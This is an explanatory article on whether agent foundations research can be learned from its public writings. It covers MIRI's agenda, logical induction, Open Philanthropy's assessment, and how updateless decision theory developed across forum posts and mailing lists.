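# The complaint that agent foundations could be learned only through personal mentorship

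## What agent foundations is and what the complaint says

Agent foundations is theoretical research on the nature of agents, goals, reasoning and decision. An agent is anything that chooses its actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a chess program or an AI system not yet built. Most people who work on the subject are motivated by AI alignment, the problem of making systems more capable than humans pursue goals that are good for humans. The field began largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and has stayed small. Outsiders and newcomers have long complained that people cannot learn it from its public writings alone and need personal contact with the few who work on it.

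Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the field, recalls in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research* that people there were looking for a mathematical theory of safe AI before the deep learning revolution. They had no designs of advanced AI to examine, so they studied problems they expected almost any sufficiently advanced system to face.

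MIRI released its programme on 23 December 2014 in a paper by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, first titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". According to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute retitled the paper in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning. The new title began with "Agent Foundations", which became the field's name.

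Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use chess to illustrate what "foundations" means in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. Claude Shannon's 1950 description of an ideal player refutes this argument. The player lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of the game, then works backwards from the wins. No computer can build this whole tree of moves, but anyone who has the idea of it, which Poe did not, knows what a practical chess program must approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of understanding for general intelligence. MIRI called the core of the project highly reliable agent design, meaning a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and decide.

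### The problems

Decision theory studies how to identify the best action open to an agent, given its preferences and a description of the world that contains it. This is harder than it looks when the agent is a deterministic program. The obvious method is to work out what would happen after each action and pick the best. But the program will output exactly one action, so supposing that it outputs another means supposing something false about what its code computes.

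Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the point with the prisoner's dilemma. In one version of this game, two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. If the copy's move is held fixed, defecting scores higher than cooperating, by 5 to 3 or by 1 to 0. But the same code gives the same output, so the two programs can only get 3 each or 1 each, and cooperating is better. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that ordinary causal reasoning picks the wrong action, though defenders of causal decision theory disagree. Even someone who accepts the conclusion has no general rule for which other facts must vary along with the agent's choice. Such a rule would need to cover, for example, an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or one that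 matches the agent only 98% of the time.

A reasoner is logically uncertain when it has the relevant facts but has not worked out everything that follows from them. Standard probability theory does not allow for this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of any hypothesis. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing a complex machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Someone can know exactly how the machine is built and still not know which chute the ball will come out of.

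Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is the problem of how an agent can justifiably trust another that is more intelligent than itself. It matters for any AI system that builds its own successor. The older system cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. It also cannot easily argue from their shared way of reasoning that the successor is sound, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system of sufficient strength cannot prove its own consistency.

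Embedded agency means that an agent is part of the world it reasons about. The best-known theory of ideal prediction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, places the predictor outside its environment, connected to it only by a stream of observations. A real agent has no such clean boundary. It is smaller than its world, it has to reason about itself, and its parts may have conflicting goals. MIRI came to use "embedded agency" as a heading for much of the programme.

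Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, points out that agent foundations researchers are trying to understand something in the real world with almost entirely mathematical methods, and are still unsure which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair thinks this is one reason many people do not "get" the field.

MIRI also called the intended product of such work "deconfusion", which Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, defines roughly as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense." Soares gives the example of a ten-year-old who asks what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. The child is confused, and Soares thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were too. A twenty-year-old who has learned the later concepts can avoid this confusion without being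 as good a mathematician as Georg Cantor. Soares applies the same standard to logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. He values it less for any theorem than because nobody at MIRI could have written down a theory of that kind a few years earlier. A reader who checks the proofs but never felt the earlier confusion may well not see why the theory matters.

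Much of this work first appeared on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, rather than in journals. By March 2019, MIRI called them its usual venues for public discussion, in place of its own older, more specialised forum.

### Three claims in one complaint

People who complain that agent foundations is hard to learn have meant different things, and evidence that settles one version of the complaint may not affect the others.

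The mildest version of the complaint is that a mentor speeds learning. Few people would deny this of any technical subject, and several people in agent foundations have said it or acted on it. *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* (Leong, January 2022) lists the scarcity of mentors among the obstacles newcomers face. A commenter on the post had urged people at MIRI to set up a PhD-style apprenticeship, and reported little interest. Kosoy advertised mentored places in 2023 and again in January 2026, according to LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* index, which suggests that Kosoy thinks mentoring helps.

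A stronger version of the complaint is that readers can get the results from the public texts but not learn from them how to do the research. The most useful evidence comes from an insider, Soares, who wrote in 2018 of repeatedly meeting deep misunderstandings in people who had read some of MIRI's papers and tried to infer the motives behind them. Soares also apologised for the papers, saying that those written with academic publication in mind did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what the confusion had been. Soares was admitting that the papers explained the reasons for the research badly, which leaves open whether a reader who did understand those reasons could go on to do the work.

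*A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment as a Field* (2022) addresses the complaint more directly. It asks how people are supposed to get good at this kind of research, and complains that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI has tried or what failed. That is a complaint about method, because a person who sees only the successes learns little about which approaches to abandon.

Taken literally, the complaint means that nobody can learn the field without a mentor. Neither Leong nor the commenter who wanted apprenticeships asserted this in full, and no one else on record seems to have done so. MIRI's instructions to applicants were at odds with it. According to Soares in *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, researchers generally joined the institute either by attending a workshop and building a relationship with the staff in person, or by making progress on the agenda independently and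 sending in the results. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* urges newcomers to study what earlier researchers have learned but to defer to them as little as possible, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mentor is indispensable.

A gap in the texts does not by itself show that a learner needs a mentor. That conclusion also requires the premise that whatever the texts omit can come only from a person who already has it. A learner might instead recover the missing part by attempting open problems and failing at them, or might bring it from mathematics or philosophy. A single researcher who learned alone would therefore refute the claim that a mentor is necessary, but would not show that the texts are adequate, since that researcher may have had to reinvent what they left out.

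### What a learner has to acquire

"Learning agent foundations" can mean learning at least four different things: the background mathematics, the field's results, the reasons for caring about those results, and how to choose and judge problems.

Soares and Fallenstein report that Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. The simplest interesting program cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other, though it might seem that each must wait for the other. Let C be the statement that both cooperate. If C is provable, each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so C is true. The formal system in which the programs search for proofs can verify that reasoning, so it proves "if C is provable, then C". Löb's theorem, a result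 in mathematical logic, states that a system of this kind which proves "if C is provable, then C" also proves C. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate. If an opponent is going to defect, there is no proof that it will cooperate, provided that the system proves only truths, so the program defects and nobody can exploit it.

To follow this, a learner needs background mathematics, in this case some logic and the theory of provability. Soares's guide starts beginners on set theory, computability, logic and probability. It also includes a recommendation from Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, to take the introductory class in every subfield of mathematics and to learn enough to understand all the fixed point theorems. A fixed point of a function f is an input that f returns unchanged, so that f(x) = x. Similarly, the statement C is equivalent to the statement that C is provable.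 Learners can get nearly all of this material from ordinary textbooks and university courses, without MIRI.

The next thing to learn is the result, that cooperation of this sort is possible and safe from exploitation. A careful reader can get that from the published paper.

A reader could master the theorem without seeing why it matters, and take it for a curiosity of game theory, because two programs trading proofs are a long way from any practical AI system. For Soares and Fallenstein, it bears on the question about the word "would", because the programs respond to a logical connection between their choices where no causal one exists, and practical agents will have to act among others who predict them. Soares writes in his guide that it is not meant to justify its topics, and he refers readers elsewhere for the motivation.

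The last skill is choosing and judging problems. Someone who understands the theorem and why it matters still has to decide what to work on next. They could limit the length of the proofs, replace proof with probability, or study opponents that are only 98% similar, but the theorem doesn't show which of these is worth a year of work. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to judge this before the results are in. The essay *My Research Process* extends the term to the many decisions that come up during a project, and says that taste is real but largely learned, with talent playing a part. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI used to require an extremely close fit on research taste when hiring, and was only then relaxing the requirement.

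People who say the public writings are fine and people who say they are hopeless can both be right, because the first group may be thinking of the mathematics and theorems and the second of motivation or taste.

### From 2014 to 2026

The December 2014 agenda gave outsiders their first full list of the problems. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Leong's January 2022 post began a debate about entering the field. The researcher John Wentworth replied that the difficulty is common to all preparadigmatic research, meaning work in a field whose members do not yet share problems, methods or standards.

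MIRI has since become less central to the subject. Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, according to a footnote that a commenter quotes in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Abram Demski, one of the institute's agent foundations researchers, announced his departure in August 2024 and looked for funding. Activity has continued elsewhere. LessWrong's index lists meetings at Carnegie Mellon University for 2025 and 2026, and a fellowship called Dovetail whose fellows were giving talks in early 2026. In the slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Vincent Conitzer, who runs two research groups at Carnegie Mellon, still treats it as an open question whether agency is a good abstraction for thinking about AI and, if so, what the word would mean. Researchers in the field may also be able to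 publish in Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal with Kosoy on its senior editorial board, which is open for submissions and pays its reviewers.

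## Inferential distance between researchers and readers

One explanation for the complaint is that researchers leave out ideas they no longer notice they are using. People around MIRI call the gap between researcher and reader inferential distance, which LessWrong defines as the number of steps or concepts one person must share with another before the point can get across. The term comes from Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), which is about explaining science in general.

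In Yudkowsky's example, a biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this a strong argument, having learned how much simplicity has mattered in physics from Newton to Einstein. Someone without that background finds it only mildly interesting, because simplicity doesn't seem to help much with office politics or a broken car. The biologist may then repeat the argument or cite more fossils, but the listener first needs to know why simplicity should count in a theory's favour, and perhaps, before that, what makes some kinds of evidence better than others. By this time the listener thinks the biologist is arrogant, and the biologist thinks the listener is an idiot. Yudkowsky argues that explainers usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more.

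Far fewer readers will follow an argument with several missing steps than an argument with one. If each reader has an 80% chance of filling any given gap unaided, four in five will follow an argument with one gap, but only about a quarter will follow one with six independent gaps. The rest may not know which step they missed. Someone explaining the argument in conversation can look for that step by asking questions, whereas a writer has to guess in advance what readers already understand. So inferential distance could make people want personal contact even if everything they need could, with enough effort, go into a book.

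Yudkowsky blames the problem on evolution. He says our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people who all had the same background knowledge, so nobody had to explain more than one new concept at a time. He offers no evidence for this, but the idea of inferential distance does not depend on it.

Some of his readers have also drawn a lesson for listeners, that when an expert's argument seems to have a gap, the listener is probably missing some background. That is good advice for a student of quantum mechanics, where a century of experiments supports the expert. It is riskier in a field whose results few outsiders have confirmed, because a reader who always follows it will never catch the experts in a mistake.

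### Logical induction: what a reader can check

MIRI's theory of logical induction shows where the gap between researchers and readers lies. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the share's price is 50 cents on a given day, the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 50% and will buy or sell at that price. A slow process, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds to a list of theorems day by day. A trader is a program that places orders based on past prices.

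The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. It exploits the market if its possible profits are unlimited while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. The value of the trader's holdings depends on which sentences are true, so Garrabrant and colleagues calculate it for every assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out.

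Suppose that every day the reasoner prices a sentence at 30 cents and its negation at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents, and exactly one of them will pay $1. The trader gains 20 cents a day, or $200 after a thousand days, without knowing what the sentence means. A reasoner that meets the criterion therefore cannot keep offering such prices.

A similar argument shows that each price must settle down in the long run. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 20 cents each time. It would also keep its possible losses small by never holding more than one share, so the criterion rules out endless swings.

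Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, a condition that looks arbitrary until the reader sees what it prevents. Consider a sentence that states that its own price today is below 50 cents, where a share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Traders should buy if the price is below 50 cents and sell otherwise. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market. When orders change continuously, there must be a price between those at which a trader buys and sells where the trader does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to construct an algorithm that meets the logical induction criterion.

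A patient reader who knows some logic can check all of this from the paper alone, and can also see how much the criterion achieves. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that a good reasoner about mathematics might have, most of them from earlier literature. They designed their algorithm to have two of these: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. They prove that ten more follow. They also acknowledge that the algorithm is far too slow to be practical and has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about.

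The mathematics has reached people outside MIRI. The University of Cambridge's *Logical Induction* announces a session on the algorithm and introduces the problem through unproved conjectures about prime numbers, which readers can understand without a background in AI alignment.

### What the paper leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues do give reasons for their work. They begin with logical uncertainty, pointing out that if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, standard probability theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. Near the end, they say they are particularly interested in helping AI scientists obtain guarantees of reliability. A designer might one day relate the shortcuts in a practical system to an ideal algorithm known to behave well.

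Readers of "Logical Induction" cannot easily recover how people at MIRI used to think about uncertainty in mathematics, what was muddled about that thinking, and why clearing it up should help with alignment. Nate Soares later explained some of this elsewhere. In a public exchange in 2017, he argued that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will have to cope with logical uncertainty, and that its designers need a broad understanding of how it reasons if they are to keep it working towards its operators' goals. In 2018 he wrote, more modestly, that logical inductors give at least a clue to why people use words like "probably" about mathematics, and that AI systems may well reason in the same way. Neither claim is a theorem, so someone could check every proof in the paper, which runs to well over a hundred pages, and still reject both.

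The 2018 post in which Soares apologised for his papers also explains why they came out as they did. He knew of no venue in AI where researchers could announce that they had become a little less confused about something. It is also hard to convince people that such results are valuable, because the new statement usually sounds obvious once someone has made it. If he is right, this kind of research makes its own inferential distance hard to see, because even the researchers soon struggle to remember their earlier confusion.

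In a closing note to the same post, Soares himself used the term "inferential distance." He wrote that many people who come to find MIRI's outlook convincing think it weird or wrong at first and change their minds over months or years as they absorb it. He suggested that readers who might be in this group start early by reading books, attending workshops, or "just hanging out with folks in or near MIRI."

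Soares came closest to agreeing with the complaint here, but he recommended books as well as company. His favourite historical comparison is also a case of learning by reading. Michael Faraday could pass on his intuitions about electromagnetism only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell, by Soares's account, turned those intuitions into equations by reading Faraday's work.

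It is also unclear why people change their minds over those months or years. They may learn the missing steps. But people who spend years with a group tend to pick up its opinions anyway, and those who remain unconvinced tend to leave. Soares allowed for something like this when he addressed his advice to readers who thought that if they changed their minds, it would be because MIRI was right and not because of "false-but-compelling ideas." He did not explain how they could tell which had happened.

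### Dewey's assessment

The best test of whether inferential distance explains the field's poor reception comes from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. In 2016 it recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite strong reservations about the research. It explained the decision at length because it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own view of highly reliable agent design, the core of MIRI's programme.

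Dewey had talked with MIRI researchers in person and online over five years, and he and others at Open Philanthropy had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for MIRI's agent foundations work, consulting MIRI as they went. The detailed versions did not seem to capture MIRI's views very well and did not persuade Open Philanthropy's staff, so Dewey used a simpler one. It holds that people may be unable to intervene once an advanced AI system is capable enough. Designers who have no satisfying account of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should work out that account first.

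Dewey's experience is some evidence against the idea that personal contact solves the problem. Talking with researchers provides less contact than working under one, but Dewey had far more access than most newcomers will ever get, and he still often came away without clear reasons.

Dewey concluded that this research, if it reached maturity, had about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He would have put the chance at about 20% if little other alignment research were going on. He halved it because he thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. If that worked, he thought, MIRI's theory would add little.

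Much of his doubt was about whether the theory would ever apply to real systems. He could find no case in which the kind of complete description of reasoning MIRI wanted had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in an AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, was a useful source of inspiration. He granted that logical uncertainty might be useful in the same way, but MIRI was claiming much more than that.

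He also gave weight to how few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had asked eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and one graduate student) and its own technical advisers to review five papers. According to MIRI (2016), the outside reviewers assessed work on logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) responded to the reviews of three of the papers and said there were four internal advisers. Open Philanthropy concluded, very tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other technical work.

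Dewey accepted that poor communication explained some of the lack of interest, since MIRI was outside the academic system and did not write about its work as academics do. But the reviewers had generally given thoughtful and, as far as he could tell, accurate descriptions of the papers' questions, conclusions and intended relevance to AI risk. Some found particular papers novel and impressive. He argued that people put off by an unfamiliar style would have been less accurate and more dismissive. He was only moderately confident of this for the outside reviewers, but more confident for the advisers, whom he knew well. He added that other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to build systems that accept correction, had interested AI researchers much more.

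This is good evidence against a crude misunderstanding. It is weaker evidence against the kind Yudkowsky described, because the listener in his example could accurately report that the biologist favours evolution for its simplicity and still not see why simplicity counts in the theory's favour. The topics that caught on may also have needed fewer inferential steps. MIRI staff also complained that Open Philanthropy had excluded from the review the only paper they sent that was written for an academic audience.

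Dewey made an exception for decision theory. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on it was a very significant step forward for philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on communication and social dynamics. He treated the two cases differently mainly because he knew a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory and thought well of it. He knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had done the same for highly reliable agent design.

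Within months, Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support early and raised it to $3.75 million, partly because of a very positive review of logical induction. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes a description of the reviewer as a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of similar standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical research. The review shows that the paper could impress at least one expert in another field. But it eased a worry about technical quality, while Dewey's 10% was about whether the work would be useful.

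### Soares's reply

In the comments on Dewey's assessment, Soares called the simple case a decent summary but amended it. He did not think that any minor flaw would lead to catastrophe, and expected that a system with a serious flaw would most likely just fail to work. He worried that some early design choices look small but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the early 1970s decision to mark the end of a text string in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later.

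He also thought that Dewey had overemphasized unknown dangers, and wrote that MIRI often focused on kinds of failure that were easy to foresee. But he explained that MIRI's work on logical uncertainty was meant to provide a general understanding of how systems reason, rather than to address a particular failure. This puzzled Dewey, who had believed that thinking about failures was the wrong way to understand the research. The example seemed to him to confirm that. MIRI's side replied that foreseeable failures shape the whole programme, although no problem on the agenda matches a single failure. For instance, a better theory of what would happen if an agent acted differently should help people understand advanced systems generally, and so deal with deception, unstable goals and several other problems.

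After five years and more than 100 hours, a well-informed critic was still unsure how MIRI chose its problems, but a few paragraphs of conversation made it clearer.

### Telling failed communication from disagreement

A reader may be unconvinced because the writer failed to get the reasons across, or because the reader understood them and found them weak. An obvious check is to ask the critic to state the argument and see whether its supporters accept that version. Dewey more or less passed, although Soares made substantial corrections.

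A harder check is whether the two sides can agree on which premise they dispute. Dewey was unsure how far he and MIRI differed about whether the theory would apply to early advanced systems, and he suspected that their main dispute might be about the prospects of other approaches. Two sides that cannot identify their disagreement probably still need to explain their views to each other more fully.

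Dewey's main objections would stand even if MIRI's reasoning were explained perfectly. A reader could follow every step and still observe that similar theories have not helped engineers, or think that learning from human examples is a better bet. His assessment therefore looks mostly like disagreement, with some confusion about how the problems connect to the dangers. Better writing might have removed the confusion, but it would probably not have changed the 10% much.

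Supporters of a theory can always answer a critic by saying that the critic has not understood it yet. To be taken seriously, they should be able to name the step the critic is missing, and the critic's view should shift once they explain it. Dewey's exception for decision theory suggests another safeguard, which is to ask what people with no stake in the work concluded after studying it closely.

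### Altair's attempt in 2025

Altair opened his 2025 explanation of the field by admitting that its ideas are not well communicated, and asked readers to help. Conversations kept going badly when people asked him what experiments he planned to do. He could hardly think how an experiment would be relevant. He wrote that researchers like him already have enough information about agents but don't understand it. He compared the field to the theory of computation, much of which people worked out before they had built computers.

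The longest reply, which was longer than the post, came from an outsider to AI safety. The commenter wrote that virtually every attempt on LessWrong to explain agent foundations had been just as unsatisfying, and that the field is hard to explain "because agent foundations doesn't make sense."

The critic argued that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that people overlook this because they hear only about the exceptions. Computation, in the critic's view, may be a rare example of an intuitive idea that turned out to have a neat formal theory. The critic added that humans and current AI models are at least partly agents and can be studied, so if a theory doesn't help us understand either, there is little reason to trust it about more powerful systems. Another commenter objected that thought experiments and mathematics had produced many of the central concepts of science,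 including several of Galileo's and Einstein's. The critic replied that scientists kept those ideas because they later checked them against observation.

Part of the quarrel turned out to be about the word "experiments", which Altair explained he had not meant to cover all contact with reality. He constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched the world, and he meant to apply his theory once he had one. After more than three years he still did not have one, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more. He guessed that some of the confusion arose because people expected results sooner. The critic accepted that Altair aimed to reduce the risk from AI, but said that the post still did not make clear how his work connected to that aim.

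Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter likened the field to string theory because both study things nobody can test. Altair called this a misconception, since he wanted a general theory of agency that would make testable predictions about present systems. The commenter replied that, whatever its goal, the field worked by studying idealised superintelligence, and asked to see the predictions. Another researcher denied that most people in the field work that way and gave an example of a prediction he had made. He had predicted that language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at a forecasting task based on Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, and apparently they are. He conceded that the link to agent foundations was loose.

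The request for predictions is fair, and explaining the field better will not meet it. Some readers did understand Altair's point, though. One had at first doubted that researchers could do without experiments, but reported that a passage in the post made the idea clear. The same reader then questioned whether agents would be as tractable as computation, because they might be more like the complex systems that scientists can understand only by observing and simulating them.

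## Results scattered across forum posts and comments

A newcomer willing to learn every missing step still has to find where someone wrote it down. In agent foundations, that may be a forum post, a comment under someone else's post, or an email. Updateless decision theory, one of the field's best-known ideas, illustrates this search. Most of the texts that shaped the theory are now public.

### The coin and the $100

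The usual introduction is *Counterfactual Mugging*, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009. A being called Omega, which never lies and can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks you for $100. On heads, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You learn all this only after the coin has landed tails, and you must decide whether to pay.

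Nothing you do now will bring you the $10,000. But a policy of paying costs $100 half the time and earns $10,000 the other half, so it is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 on average. A policy of refusing is worth nothing. Anyone who knew of the game in advance would want to commit to paying, and the puzzle is whether someone who never had that chance should pay anyway.

According to LessWrong's wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents following either of the two leading theories of rational choice refuse to pay. Causal decision theory considers what an action brings about, and evidential decision theory considers what it is evidence for. Once the coin has landed, neither kind of agent sees anything to gain by paying, though both would have agreed to pay if Omega had asked early enough. Omega would have to ask a causal agent before copying it to make the prediction. An evidential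 agent will still agree after that, as long as it has not seen the coin, a distinction the page makes in a footnote.

Much of the argument about the puzzle is in the comments under Nesov's post. One commenter gave what may be the clearest case for paying. If Omega told you that it would have given you $10,000, but that you had refused to pay when it simulated you, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. The commenter argued that the way to be that sort of person is to pay when asked. Another commenter objected that the coin has already landed, so the even chances no longer exist.

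A third invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega. Someone later calculated that paying is the better policy if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below 9/29, or about 31%. They assumed that Omega's prize is ten times the payment, but in Nesov's version it is a hundred times. With his figures, and a chance *p* of meeting No-mega, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so the threshold is about 33%. The error changes the threshold only slightly, but a newcomer has to redo the calculation to find that out.

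The puzzle's history is also in the comments. In 2013, four years after the post, a commenter pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described much the same puzzle in 2007 and credited it to Joshua Von Korff.

### Dai's theory and its correction

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, proposed a decision theory in his August 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He wrote it because he saw little hope that Eliezer Yudkowsky would soon publish his own "timeless decision theory", and he based it partly on ideas discussed on the forum.

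Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program, S, that receives an input and must choose an output. The world is another program that runs S, perhaps more than once. S estimates how the world program would run if S returned each possible output, then chooses the output with the highest expected utility. It still considers possibilities that its input seems to rule out. In the coin problem, Dai's agent starts with $100. If it pays on heads, it ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, the same as in Nesov's version, although Nesov's agent pays on tails.

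The theory depends on two things that Dai labelled as open problems. One is a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which somehow tells S how likely each consequence of its output is. The other is a faithful translation of human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Yudkowsky had also not yet published his timeless decision theory. A commenter complained that people in the thread kept referring to it and asked what exactly they thought they were talking about. Yudkowsky's paper came out in 2010, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, begun by Issa Rice.

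By then Dai had found a mistake in his theory, which he corrected in February 2010 in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. LessWrong's wiki gives a simple example of the problem. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if it had seen the other side, and they pay nothing unless the two choices match. If the agent expects its other self to take $10, its own best choice is $10. The other self can reason the same way, and both then take $10 when they could have had $20.

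The corrected version, UDT1.1, instead chooses a whole policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. This example has four policies. Two produce a mismatch and earn nothing, one earns $10, and one earns $20, so the agent chooses the policy that earns $20.

A reader of only the 2009 post will not learn this from its text, though a note at the end gives the theory's later name and refers readers to the wiki. The 2010 post also appears in a list of nearly a hundred later posts and comments that link to the 2009 post. About two-thirds of these are comments, including two in threads for "stupid questions".

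Even experienced readers have missed the correction. In March 2024, a reader who had written posts on closely related questions commented on *UDT1.01*, the first of ten planned posts meant to turn the theory into a workable algorithm. This reader thought that the original theory already chose the best overall policy. After someone else pointed out the 2010 post, Dai quoted its opening, where he had explained the mistake. When discussing examples in 2009, he had often described the program as finding the best overall policy, but his definition told it to find only the best output for the input it had received. He had assumed that choosing outputs this way would produce the best overall policy.

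Gary Drescher proposed the next problem, "agent simulates predictor", on a private mailing list in April 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev published it on LessWrong thirteen months later. It arises when an updateless program has much more computing time than the program it is dealing with. In one of Dai's examples, two updateless programs play the prisoner's dilemma, and the one with more time works out the other's move by running its code. Because that move now looks fixed, defecting looks best.

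Dai's proposed solution, UDT2, has each program choose what to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. He sent it to the mailing list in 2011. According to Timelines Wiki, the idea appeared in public in a post by Slepnev in September 2013 and in a comment by Dai in January 2014. For more than two years, a newcomer who wanted to know the latest version of the theory had to know somebody on the list. Dai has since reposted the original message. In December 2025, LessWrong's wiki page *Agent Simulates Predictor* was still a stub with a list of posts.

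### Formal versions and neighbouring papers

A reader who wants a precise statement can find one in a short note, McAllister (2011), *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. It defines the expected utility of a policy *f* as

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*),

where the sum runs over every possible history *E* of the world, U gives the value of that history and M gives its weight if the agent follows *f*. The agent finds the policy with the highest total and then does whatever that policy prescribes for its input. McAllister's note is exact about everything except the hard part, since M is Dai's mathematical intuition under another name. A copy of the note is on someone else's personal website.

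*UDT1.01* explains why the formula is impractical as an algorithm. Suppose an agent makes one of two observations and takes one of two actions at each of ten steps. It can encounter 1,023 sequences of observations before its last action, so it has 2^1,023 policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. The post also argues that research stalled because people wanted the theory to work in every conceivable environment, including those that reward exactly one policy and punish all others, where no shortcut can help. Its author planned to put only the first and last posts of the series on the Alignment Forum.

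Formal papers also exist, but most are about related theories. Daniel Hintze compared UDT1.1 with three rivals in a 2014 paper for MIRI. In 2017 Nate Soares and Ben Levinstein released "Cheating Death in Damascus", and Yudkowsky and Soares released "Functional Decision Theory". LessWrong's wiki quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse the second paper's method for working out what would happen if a program gave a different output. A reader who starts with that paper, which looks like the finished version of UDT, will learn a related theory and may not realise it.

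*Anthropic Decision Theory*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies the same approach to puzzles about how many copies of an observer exist. It calls its theory a special case of updateless and functional decision theory, but cites Soares and Fallenstein for the latter instead of Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Where the texts are

A reader has to use most of the places where people have published agent foundations research just to follow one idea, updateless decision theory.

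| Place | What is or was there | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Public mailing lists | Early ideas, including a 2006 email that Dai later called "proto-UDT" | Archives online |
| Decision theory workshop list | Drescher's problem, UDT2 | Private, with some messages reposted |
| LessWrong | Posts and comments since 2009 | Active |
| Old LessWrong wiki | Definitions and reading lists | Still online beside its replacement |
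| MIRI's website | Papers and announcements | Active |
| Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (agentfoundations.org) | MIRI's specialist forum, opened in November 2014 | The Alignment Forum, launched as a beta in July 2018, took its place |
| Arbital | Explanations of alignment and mathematics, mostly from 2015 to 2017 | Discontinued in 2017 and moved to LessWrong in 2025 |

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists seven venues for Dai alone.

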